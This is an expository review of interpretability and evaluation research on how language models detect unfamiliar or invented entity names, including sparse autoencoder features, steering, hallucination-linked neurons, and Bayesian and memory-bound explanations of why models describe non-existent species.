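Here x is the vector, the d's are the directions, the a's are their strengths and b is a fixed vector. Training penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A direction with a nonzero strength often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Such directions are called features, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero.

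If a feature is active mainly on unfamiliar names, that is a correlation. To find out whether it affects the answer, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the vector while the model is running:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model starts refusing, and a push of the same size in a random direction does not have this effect, the feature's direction can cause refusals.

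### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study entity recognition in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted each model to complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

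The unknown entities in this dataset are therefore real things that the model has few or no facts about. The labels are also approximate, because a model can guess a song's genre correctly without knowing the song.

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues recorded whether it was active on the last token of each name. They then calculated a separation score:

separation score for unknown names = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

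A feature that was active on 80 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.75 for unknown names, the difference between the two rates. The score for known names subtracts the unknown rate from the known rate. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The model therefore seems to distinguish known names from unknown ones many layers before it produces an answer.

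Some features worked for only one type of entity. To find general ones, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the top one. They did this once for known names and once for unknown names, leaving out features that were often active on ordinary text.

The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which each change one word of a famous title. The feature can evidently respond to a small change in a familiar name, but these few chosen examples don't show how often it does.

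A test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended gives a better idea of how reliable the features are:

| Model | "Unknown" feature active (%) | "Known" feature active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 13.4 |

The "unknown" feature was more active than the "known" one in all three models, but it missed between 24 and 47 percent of the songs that the models should not have known. Some of the misses may not be mistakes, since a new song can share its title with an old one.

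Predictability alone does not explain the features, even though the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict than those of an obscure one. Ferrando and colleagues found that, in a large sample of web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the predictability of the token was never higher than 0.067.

### What happens when researchers change the features

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Without intervention, it refused some of them. When they increased the activation of the "unknown" feature, it refused almost all of them, whatever the type of entity. It even refused a question about a well-known basketball player.

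They also altered the model's parameters so that no layer could add anything in the direction of the "unknown" feature, and refusals fell sharply. This is strong evidence that the feature contributes to refusals in the unsteered model, because the change removed something the model had been using.

Raising the "known" feature had a smaller effect. It made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B it did not reduce them at all. The other effects also appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, but they were weaker. The experiments therefore provide better evidence that the "unknown" feature causes refusals than that the "known" feature causes hallucinations.

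The vectors added to steer the model were about twice as long as the vector they changed, and making them longer did not always produce more refusals. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it knew nothing about, was born in Berlin. With α at 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his surname to Barnhart.

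The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning reuses a mechanism learned in pre-training. This would fit Liu and colleagues' Llama 2 results, where refusals became more frequent and more selective after tuning. The base model may already have distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones but not yet learned to refuse.

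### How an unknown name affects the search for facts

Models recall facts about a name in stages. Early layers combine the name's tokens into the vector for its last token. In later layers, components called attention heads copy relevant facts from that vector to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two such heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

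Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced the weight even for a known name, and raising the "known" feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore lead the model to retrieve less information as well as making a refusal more likely.

The researchers compared the effects with those of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten did, and in Llama, more than all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced attention more than only one of them, though the next-best "unknown" feature did so more than nine. The general pattern holds across the three models, but the importance of the best feature varies.

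The models' own reports of what they knew were less reliable than the features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction, but the "known" feature moved them only slightly. So a model can contain information that an entity is unknown without its answers reflecting this.

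### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the same problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace its neurons, the individual units within a layer. They used the copy to trace which features influenced an answer, then checked the results by changing those features in the real model.

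The main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball", a sensible guess because the next word is very likely to be a sport. But when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

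A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. They received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthened this effect. These also seemed to be on by default, since an ordinary first name helped activate them. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but too weakly to change the answer.

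When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features:

- Raising the "known" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
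- Lowering the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" in place of "Basketball".
- Raising the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse.

The last result was unexpected. It suggests either that an unfamiliar-name signal cannot easily override strong evidence that the model knows the answer, or that the features found are only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that they had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects.

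In this account, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses unless something signals that the name is familiar, whereas the Gemma experiments centre on a feature that becomes active when the name is unknown. The two accounts are compatible, because a feature that is on by default and switched off by familiar names would also look like a detector of unknown names.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

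Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Lowering them substantially in the Karpathy question eventually made the model refuse, and raising them in the Batson question made it hallucinate. So in the Karpathy case, recognising the name helped to switch off the default even though the model did not have the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that may be closer to doubt about a particular answer. It was active just before the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model, began to reply. It was also active on sentences about undisclosed facts, such as one saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature was stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73), compared with 50% by chance. This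 result is correlational, and it leaves many wrong answers undetected.

The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku are valuable because it is more capable than the Gemma models, but they come from a handful of selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their copy of the model also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it could not have shown whether unfamiliar names change those patterns, as they do in Gemma.

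### Familiarity as a matter of degree

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* examines whether models register a name as simply known or unknown, or as familiar to some degree. It covers twelve chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 families. Bielik and PLLuM were trained extensively on Polish text. The questions were in Polish and concerned 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranging from famous to obscure by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones.

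For each model, the study trained a probe, a simple classifier, on internal vectors taken from the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. In the largest model of each family, the probe distinguished real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters of the name reached 0.79, so the probe's success could come partly from how the names are spelled.

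In Bielik and PLLuM, the scores also rose with popularity. Their average correlation with page views was between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Training on Polish text seems to be the reason. When PLLuM's developers trained two existing models further on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Familiarity therefore seems to be a matter of degree, at least in models with enough exposure to the subject.

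These readings are correlational, but the study also steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction, which is the average vector for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. The table shows how often the model refused before and after steering, with 42 athletes in each group.

| Athletes | No steering (%) | Towards "familiar" (%) | Towards "unfamiliar" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
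| Well known | 24 | 0 | 100 |
| Real but obscure | 81 | 0 | – |
| Invented | 64 | 0 | – |

Pushing the model towards "familiar" made it write fluent biographies of people who do not exist. This effect was much stronger than that of the "known" feature in Gemma 2. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

The study shows that strong steering along this direction can cause or prevent refusals in one 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4, but not that the direction normally determines when the model refuses. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score was little better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma 4 would refuse to answer questions about without steering. The study also applied the steering to every token of the answer and tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it.

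### Recognising a gap and acting on it

Gemma 4 12B refused in 246 of 400 answers about invented entities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen 3 models never refused in 400 answers each, although the probe could distinguish real from invented names in all of them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* concludes that these models had the information but no policy of acting on it.

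This cannot be true of Qwen 3 in general, because Jung and Gonen found in *PHANTOMBENCH* that the 14B model refused more than 90 percent of questions about made-up things. The difference may be due to the language or to the Polish prompt, which asked for a one-sentence answer. Asking for short answers made an earlier Qwen model hallucinate more on SyntHal. So whether the same model acts on its lack of knowledge may depend on the setting.

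A model can therefore hallucinate because it fails to detect that a name is unfamiliar, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from the answers alone, and the remedies may differ. Better detection would not help much if the model had already detected that the name was unfamiliar.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination while a model is writing its answer. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled ten answers to every trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing. They then measured each neuron's contribution to the words that contained the answer by dividing the length of the vector the neuron adds by the length of the layer's total output.

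A classifier used these contributions to predict which answers were wrong, with a penalty for using more neurons. It needed at most 0.035 percent of the neurons. Gao and colleagues call those that predicted a wrong answer H-neurons, for "hallucination-associated neurons".

They also tested the classifiers on questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table shows how often the classifiers were right. The last column is for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

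| Model | Trivia (%) | Non-existent things (%) | Non-existent things, random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The results above 90 percent are impressive because the classifiers were trained only on trivia. But the only correct answer to a question about a non-existent thing is a refusal or a correction, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing refusals from other answers, without detecting anything specific to invention. The 80.9 percent for random neurons in Mistral 7B suggests that this can be quite easy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons did worse than random ones.

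To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. They conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to comply with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. They did not repeat this experiment on the questions about non-existent things, so their evidence about made-up names is only correlational.

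Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Sets of two to nine neurons again predicted wrong answers, very well for biomedical questions but only modestly for questions people typed into a search engine. The causal effects were small. Switching off the neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. More than half of the drop may therefore not have been specific to these neurons.

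Cavus and colleagues found that switching off "hallucination" neurons made a model less accurate, possibly because they counted refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would score lower. They measured accuracy rather than acceptance of false premises, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

The study found good reason to doubt that these neurons are special. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out, and none was selected for all three sets of questions. The method probably picks a few neurons from a much larger group that carries the same information.

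### Directions from matched questions

Comparing known names with unknown ones can also pick up other differences, because famous people have different kinds of names and attract different questions. Itai and colleagues reduced this problem with their matched questions, which differ only in the name. For 64 pairs, they averaged the vectors for the fictional and real names separately, then subtracted one average from the other. They call the result an abstention direction.

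They tested the direction on 128 other pairs, mainly with Qwen 3 4B, which has 36 layers, and also with Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the direction in the middle layers of the Qwen model increased refusals, and subtracting it reduced them. The effect was similar whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. Random directions had no systematic effect, and a direction calculated from unmatched questions had a weaker one. Matching the questions therefore seems to isolate something that affects refusal.

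Adding the direction also made the model refuse more questions about real things. This kind of steering changes how readily a model refuses, but does not necessarily make it better at telling real names from fictional ones. Itai and colleagues made the test pairs the same way as the 64 original pairs, so they do not know whether the direction would work on other kinds of questions. In both their experiments and those on H-neurons, the signals involved here partly overlapped with those behind safety refusals.

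### Did any of these studies use merged names?

None of these studies tested a set of names known to be made by merging real ones. The table shows which unfamiliar names each study used and whether researchers changed the model's internal activity while asking about them.

| Study | Models | Unfamiliar names | Evidence for those names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | 2B, 8B and 9B | Mostly real things the model got wrong | Causal |
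| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A few individual people | Causal |
| *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* | 1.5B to 14B | Obscure and invented Polish people and cities | Correlational, and causal for athletes in one 12B model |
| Gao and colleagues | 4B to 70B | Made-up things, including medicines | Correlational |
| Itai and colleagues | 3B and 4B | Names from a collection of fictional texts | Causal |

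"Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" come close, but they are only two examples, and each keeps most of one famous title instead of combining two names. The medicine questions may come even closer. For these, Gao and colleagues cite *HalluLens*, which makes its medicine names by merging, but they do not explain how they made "volor pri octacap".

Invented people are a poor substitute for other invented things with names made from real ones, because most real people's names already combine a common first name with a surname that others share. "Michael Batkin" is unusual only because the model has no information about anyone with that name. The Polish study also did not control for how common the parts of its invented names were, so its results cannot show whether familiar parts make the whole name seem more familiar.

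The public autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B make a direct test possible. In *HalluLens*, this model accepted 70.5 percent of merged animals as real. Researchers could give it the same names and check whether the "unknown" feature is active. If the feature is usually inactive, the model is not detecting that the names are unfamiliar, but if it is usually active, the model has that information and describes the animals anyway.

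## Why does a name made of familiar parts pass for a real one?

A model could describe *Penapis lusitanica* for at least three reasons. The familiar parts may make the whole name seem familiar. The name may contain enough clues for the model to produce a plausible description. Or the model may treat the name as that of a real but obscure species, since most unfamiliar Latin names belong to one. More than one of these explanations could be right, but they make different predictions.

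### Do familiar parts make the whole name seem familiar?

Well-known names activate internal features that help switch off a model's tendency to refuse. If *Penapis* and *lusitanica* each activated such features slightly, the model might treat the pair as a name it knows. If this is right, models should accept a merged name more often when its parts are more common.

Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more on disease names such as "hemophilia lymphoma" than on a medical set that included blended words. This seems to fit the idea that familiar parts make a name pass for a real one, but a model can work out a meaning for such a term even if it has correctly identified the phrase as new.

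Other evidence counts against the idea. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, showed pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which one the model knew more about. The models could also answer "both equally" or "neither". In 684 comparisons between a fictional entity and a real one the model knew, the models chose the fictional one or called a tie only once. When both were fictional, they answered "neither" at least 95 percent of the time.

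The fictional entities included researchers, company founders and medallists, and people's names are mostly made of common parts. If such parts were enough to make a whole name seem known, the models should have treated many of these names as real.

The test favoured the models, though, because it asked about their own knowledge and offered "neither" as an answer. A request to describe an animal doesn't do either of these things. Surnames may also be a special case. A model learns from many examples that people called Brown have little in common, but species of *Penapis* have a great deal in common, so a familiar genus is a better reason to think one knows something about the animal.

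The models' answers were also a poor guide to what each model knew. Among entities that a model knew, its rankings barely correlated with how well it had described them (between −0.09 and 0.04). They correlated strongly with how many of the 36 models in the wider study knew the entity (0.72 to 0.76). Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected general fame. A made-up name is an easy case because it has no fame.

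### How much can a model infer from the name?

A Latin species name includes the genus, which implies a lot about the species. A model that has learned that *Psychomyiella* is a genus of caddisflies can describe the larvae of *Psychomyiella retortus* without misidentifying the full name as one that appeared in its training data.

The answer about *Koponeniella brandegeei* that Bang and colleagues quote shows how far this can go. It has four parts:

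- It is a plant. Every question in the test specifies what kind of thing the name refers to.
- It belongs to the genus *Koponeniella*. The name states this.
- It flowers. So do most known plant species.
- It is native to Mexico. The word *brandegeei* honours a person called Brandegee, and the botanist Townshend Stith Brandegee is known for his work on the plants of Baja California.

The model may not have reasoned in this way, but it could have produced the whole answer without any facts about the species.

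Li and Shi had to deal with the same problem when they designed their main test, NameRank. They asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 real people and things, giving a few words of context such as a person's job and field. An entity's score is the share of models that recognise it:

NameRank = number of models that recognise the entity ÷ 36

A judge model counts an answer as recognition only if it contains a specific true fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the question. Under an earlier, looser rule, scores rose when Li and Shi added a clause naming the software or company a person had created, because models repeated the clause in their answers. Under the stricter rule, adding the clause changed scores by an average of −0.01 across 11 people.

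Fictional people and products scored 0.02 or less on NameRank, but fictional research papers scored 0.06, or about two models in 36. Li and Shi attribute the higher score to the papers' titles, which describe their contents and so make plausible guesses easier. This supports the idea that an informative name helps a model sound knowledgeable. The scores do not measure how often the models made things up, because a refusal and a fluent false biography both score zero.

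If inference from the name matters, models should accept more informative names more often. The results in *HalluLens* are broadly consistent with this. Models accepted merged species names more often than merged medicine names, and one of the medicine names, "Dalevo-M Granules", gives no hint of what the medicine treats. But the difference could also come from models being more cautious about medical questions.

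Inference also cannot explain every description. The model that described *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* as an earthworm cannot have inferred this from the genus. Good inference can also expose a merged name, if a model detects that a Chilean genus is an odd match for a Portuguese species name.

### Is it reasonable to assume that the species exists?

Taxonomists have named roughly two million species, and most of them appear in very few texts. Nearly all the well-formed Latin names in a model's training data are real, including those the model has retained nothing about. So when another such name is unfamiliar, the most likely explanation is that the species is real and the model lacks information about it.

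Li and Shi's results show that a model's failure to recognise a name is weak evidence that the person does not exist. They asked 36 models about all 103 medallists from a 2009 Chinese programming olympiad. For 46 of them, no model produced a specific true fact, and the same was true of three fictional medallists. A model that treated every unrecognised name as fictional would have been wrong about dozens of real people.

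Bayes' rule gives the probability that an unfamiliar name is real:

P(real | unfamiliar) = P(unfamiliar | real) × P(real) ÷ P(unfamiliar)

Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 species names, of which 990 are real and 10 are made up. The model is unfamiliar with 20 percent of the real names, or 198, and with all 10 made-up ones. Of these 208 unfamiliar names, 198, or about 95 percent, are real, so the model would be right to treat any one of them as probably real.

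Being 95 percent sure that the species exists does not help the model work out where it lives. Suppose that 40 percent of the unfamiliar real species live in forests, no other habitat is as common, and the model has no other clue. Its best guess is then a forest, but the probability that the species exists and lives in one is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent. If the model also guesses the diet, with an independent 50 percent chance of being right, the probability that the whole description is true falls to 19 percent.

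Knowing the genus can improve these odds. If 90 percent of the species in a genus live in deserts, the probability that the unfamiliar species exists and lives in a desert is about 86 percent. But that confidence comes from knowledge of the genus, so the model can answer, "I don't know this species, but most of its relatives live in deserts," which is true even if the species does not exist.

The probability that the species exists also depends heavily on who is asking, what they ask and how much the model knows. The table applies the same rule to other invented numbers.

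| Situation | Names that are real (%) | Real names the model does not know (%) | Chance that an unfamiliar name is real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 99 | 20 | 95 |
| Questions from users who doubt that the species exists | 70 | 20 | 32 |
| A test in which half the names are made up | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| Ordinary questions to a model that knows almost every species | 99 | 0.1 | 9 |

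The last row shows why a bee specialist can confidently reject *Penapis lusitanica*. Someone who knows every described species in a small genus can treat an unfamiliar name as strong evidence that the species does not exist, but a model with patchy knowledge cannot.

Clues within the name can matter as much. Suppose that 1 percent of real names and 50 percent of merged names combine words that point to different continents. Noticing such a mismatch then divides the odds that the name is real by 50. For ordinary questions, where the odds that an unfamiliar name is real are 198 to 10, this lowers the probability that it is real from 95 to about 28 percent.

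A model that assumed unfamiliar names were real would also answer that they were real when asked directly, but most models in Jung and Gonen's study usually did not. Bayes' rule could partly account for this, because people tend to ask "Is X real?" when they have doubts, so the question itself is evidence that X may not be real. But even if a term is probably real, that would not justify naming the place it came from, as GPT-OSS 20B often did. Training that rewards guessing may better explain why the model named a place.

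### Does limited memory force a model to make such mistakes?

A model may also accept a non-existent name because it has stored the real ones too imprecisely. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat the problem as membership testing, or deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. They prove that, under certain assumptions, limited memory makes some of these mistakes unavoidable.

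A Bloom filter, a common tool for checking whether a name has been stored, shows how a new name can pass for a stored one. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a name, a program uses the name to calculate several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check a name, it calculates the positions again and accepts the name if all of those bits are 1. It never rejects a stored name, but it sometimes accepts a new one because storing other names has already set the same bits to 1.

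Guo and Li's theorem covers any system for membership testing, including a neural network, and rests on four main assumptions:

- The facts are random. Nothing about a true item distinguishes it from a false one, so the system has to memorise the true ones.
- True items are sparse, meaning that they make up a vanishingly small share of all plausible items.
- The world is closed. Every item outside the stored set counts as false.
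- Memory is limited. Guo and Li measure it as the number of bits of information that the system retains about the set.

The system gives each item a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for items in the set and μ_N the distribution for items outside it. The theorem states that, as the set grows and its share of all plausible items shrinks towards zero, the memory needed for each stored item is at least:

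min KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how different two distributions are. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. Guo and Li also prove that the best possible systems reach this bound.

If the system only answers yes or no, the bound becomes a simple formula. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate and *f* the share of real items that the system wrongly rejects:

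bits per item = (1 − f) log₂[(1 − f) ÷ a] + f log₂[f ÷ (1 − a)]

| False acceptance rate (%) | Bits per item if the system accepts every real item | Bits per item if it accepts 80% of real items |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 |

A system that accepts every real item needs about 3.3 more bits of memory per item for each tenfold reduction in false acceptance. Forgetting some real items saves memory, but in the limit no finite amount of memory reduces false acceptance to zero unless the system rejects everything.

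Requiring a higher confidence score would not solve the problem. Guo and Li also analyse systems trained with log loss, a standard penalty that grows steeply when a system is confident and wrong. With limited memory, the best such system gives every true item the same high score. It gives most false items a score of zero but gives the rest that same high score, so no threshold can separate them from the true items.

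Guo and Li found roughly this pattern in practice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks scored some strings outside the set as highly as those inside it, and they used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. This model used 14 to 22 percent more information than the minimum. Pre-training made it learn faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

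The theorem shows that some false acceptance is unavoidable under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that false acceptance has to be as common as it is for merged names. Storing two million species names with a false acceptance rate of 0.1 percent would take about 20 million bits. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that density, the names would need 10 million parameters, little more than a thousandth of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. A false acceptance rate of 70 percent, the average for merged plants in *HalluLens*, requires only half a bit per name.

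Guo and Li argue that a model's effective memory for one family of facts can be much smaller than its size suggests, because training prioritizes language and reasoning. This is plausible, since the fine-tuned Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. If they are right, though, the high rates come from how training allocates memory rather than from a shortage of parameters.

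The theorem also does not explain why merged names should be harder to reject than other invented names, because it treats all items outside the set alike. The false numbers in the ISBN test came closest to merged names, since they followed the pattern of real publishers' prefixes, but Guo and Li did not compare them with false numbers that lacked this pattern. Latin names are not random facts either, and the closed-world assumption counts a real species as false if the model never learned about it.

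### Are rare things harder than invented ones?

If a model cannot tell an obscure species from an invented one, it should treat them similarly. Jung and Gonen found that refusal rates on non-existent concepts track those on rare ones, which points in this direction. Most models also used a similar mix of refusals for both, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting alternatives.

However, a correlation does not show that the rates are equal. They would be perfectly correlated even if a model always refused twice as many questions about invented things as about rare ones.

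*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers about made-up artworks and research papers with their answers about real but niche ones, using the same question templates for both. The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists and had appeared in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. There were 50 questions of each kind. Models tended to refuse when the item was made up and to hallucinate when it was real but niche.

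Fan and colleagues suggest that made-up items leave no consistent trace in the training data, whereas niche real ones often leave a faint one. Niche items therefore fall in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where the training data contains enough to prompt a guess but too little to get it right. They did not measure how often each item appeared in training data, so this remains a hypothesis. It may also matter that a guess can be correct only if the item exists.

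They overstate how well models did in *HalluLens* when they cite it as a similar finding, in which models knew enough to identify things that do not exist. Most of the models in *HalluLens* accepted more than half of the merged names. The description fits only the part of the study on places, in which Bang and colleagues sorted cities and countries into three groups by how often their names appear in books, then asked models about invented businesses and events there.

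According to the paper's main text, the false acceptance rate was lowest for places of medium frequency, but according to the appendix it was highest. Both passages explain the result by saying that models can detect when they have little information about an obscure place and have enough about a famous one to recognize that a business is not real, so they are most likely to hallucinate about places in between. This explanation fits only the appendix's result, so the sentence in the main text is probably a mistake.

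If so, the result helps to separate the explanations. Models that simply assumed unfamiliar things were real should be most accepting in obscure places, where not recognising a bookstore is the weakest evidence that it doesn't exist. The lower rate there suggests that a model also needs something to build a description from. Knowledge of the place might therefore increase hallucination at first, by supplying material, and reduce it later, by making it easier to tell that the business doesn't exist. But three groups of places are too few to establish this pattern, and they may differ in other ways.

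Merged names may belong in the same middle zone, since the training data contains each half of *Penapis lusitanica* but not the whole name. This would explain why models accept merged names more often than wholly invented ones, even though neither kind refers to anything. Fan and colleagues did not test merged names, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

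*HalluLens* cannot show how much merging matters, because its merged names and its wholly invented names also differ in subject. A better experiment would keep to one subject and vary each half of the name separately. The invented words below are illustrations, and a tester would need to check that they are not already in use.

| Genus | Second word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | *Penapis lusitanica* |
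| Real | Invented | *Penapis torvandica* |
| Invented | Real | *Melundria lusitanica* |
| Invented | Invented | *Melundria torvandica* |

The questions would have to be identical, and the names would need similar lengths and correct Latin endings. A fifth group, made up of real species the model knows nothing about, would show whether it treats rare and invented animals alike. With 2,000 names of each kind, as many as *HalluLens* has for animals, the test could reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

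If familiar parts make the whole name seem familiar, a model should accept a name more often when each of its words is more common, even if the second word carries no information about the animal. Researchers could also check whether common words make the model's internal "unknown" feature less active.

If models infer descriptions from names, they should accept an invented species name much more often when its genus is real than when its second word is. Their descriptions should also fit the genus. For example, a model should describe *Penapis torvandica* as a bee.

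If models treat well-formed names as real, they should accept all four kinds at similar rates. Warning them that half the names are made up should then reduce acceptance of every kind, although it might also make them refuse more questions about real species.

Testers could repeat the experiment with bookstores, comparing names made by combining two real shops' names with wholly invented ones such as Storyhouse. If combining real names made models more likely to accept fake animals but not fake shops, the information in Latin names would be a more likely cause than the familiarity of the parts.

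## Can a model be trained to refuse these questions and still answer the others?

Training can make a model refuse far more questions about things that do not exist. In the clearest recent case, though, it worked much less well for merged entities than for wholly invented ones. Models trained this way also often answer fewer questions about real things correctly. They need this training partly because other parts of their training can reward guessing.

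### How training can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pre-training. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any base model can do the simpler task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, apart from some correction terms that are usually small:

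rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in judging validity

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well, which pre-training encourages. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

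Tuning after pretraining could teach a model to refuse questions about things that don't exist and still answer the others. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tuning often fails to do so because developers want good results on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

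Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, so guessing beats refusing however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. Guessing then pays only if:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

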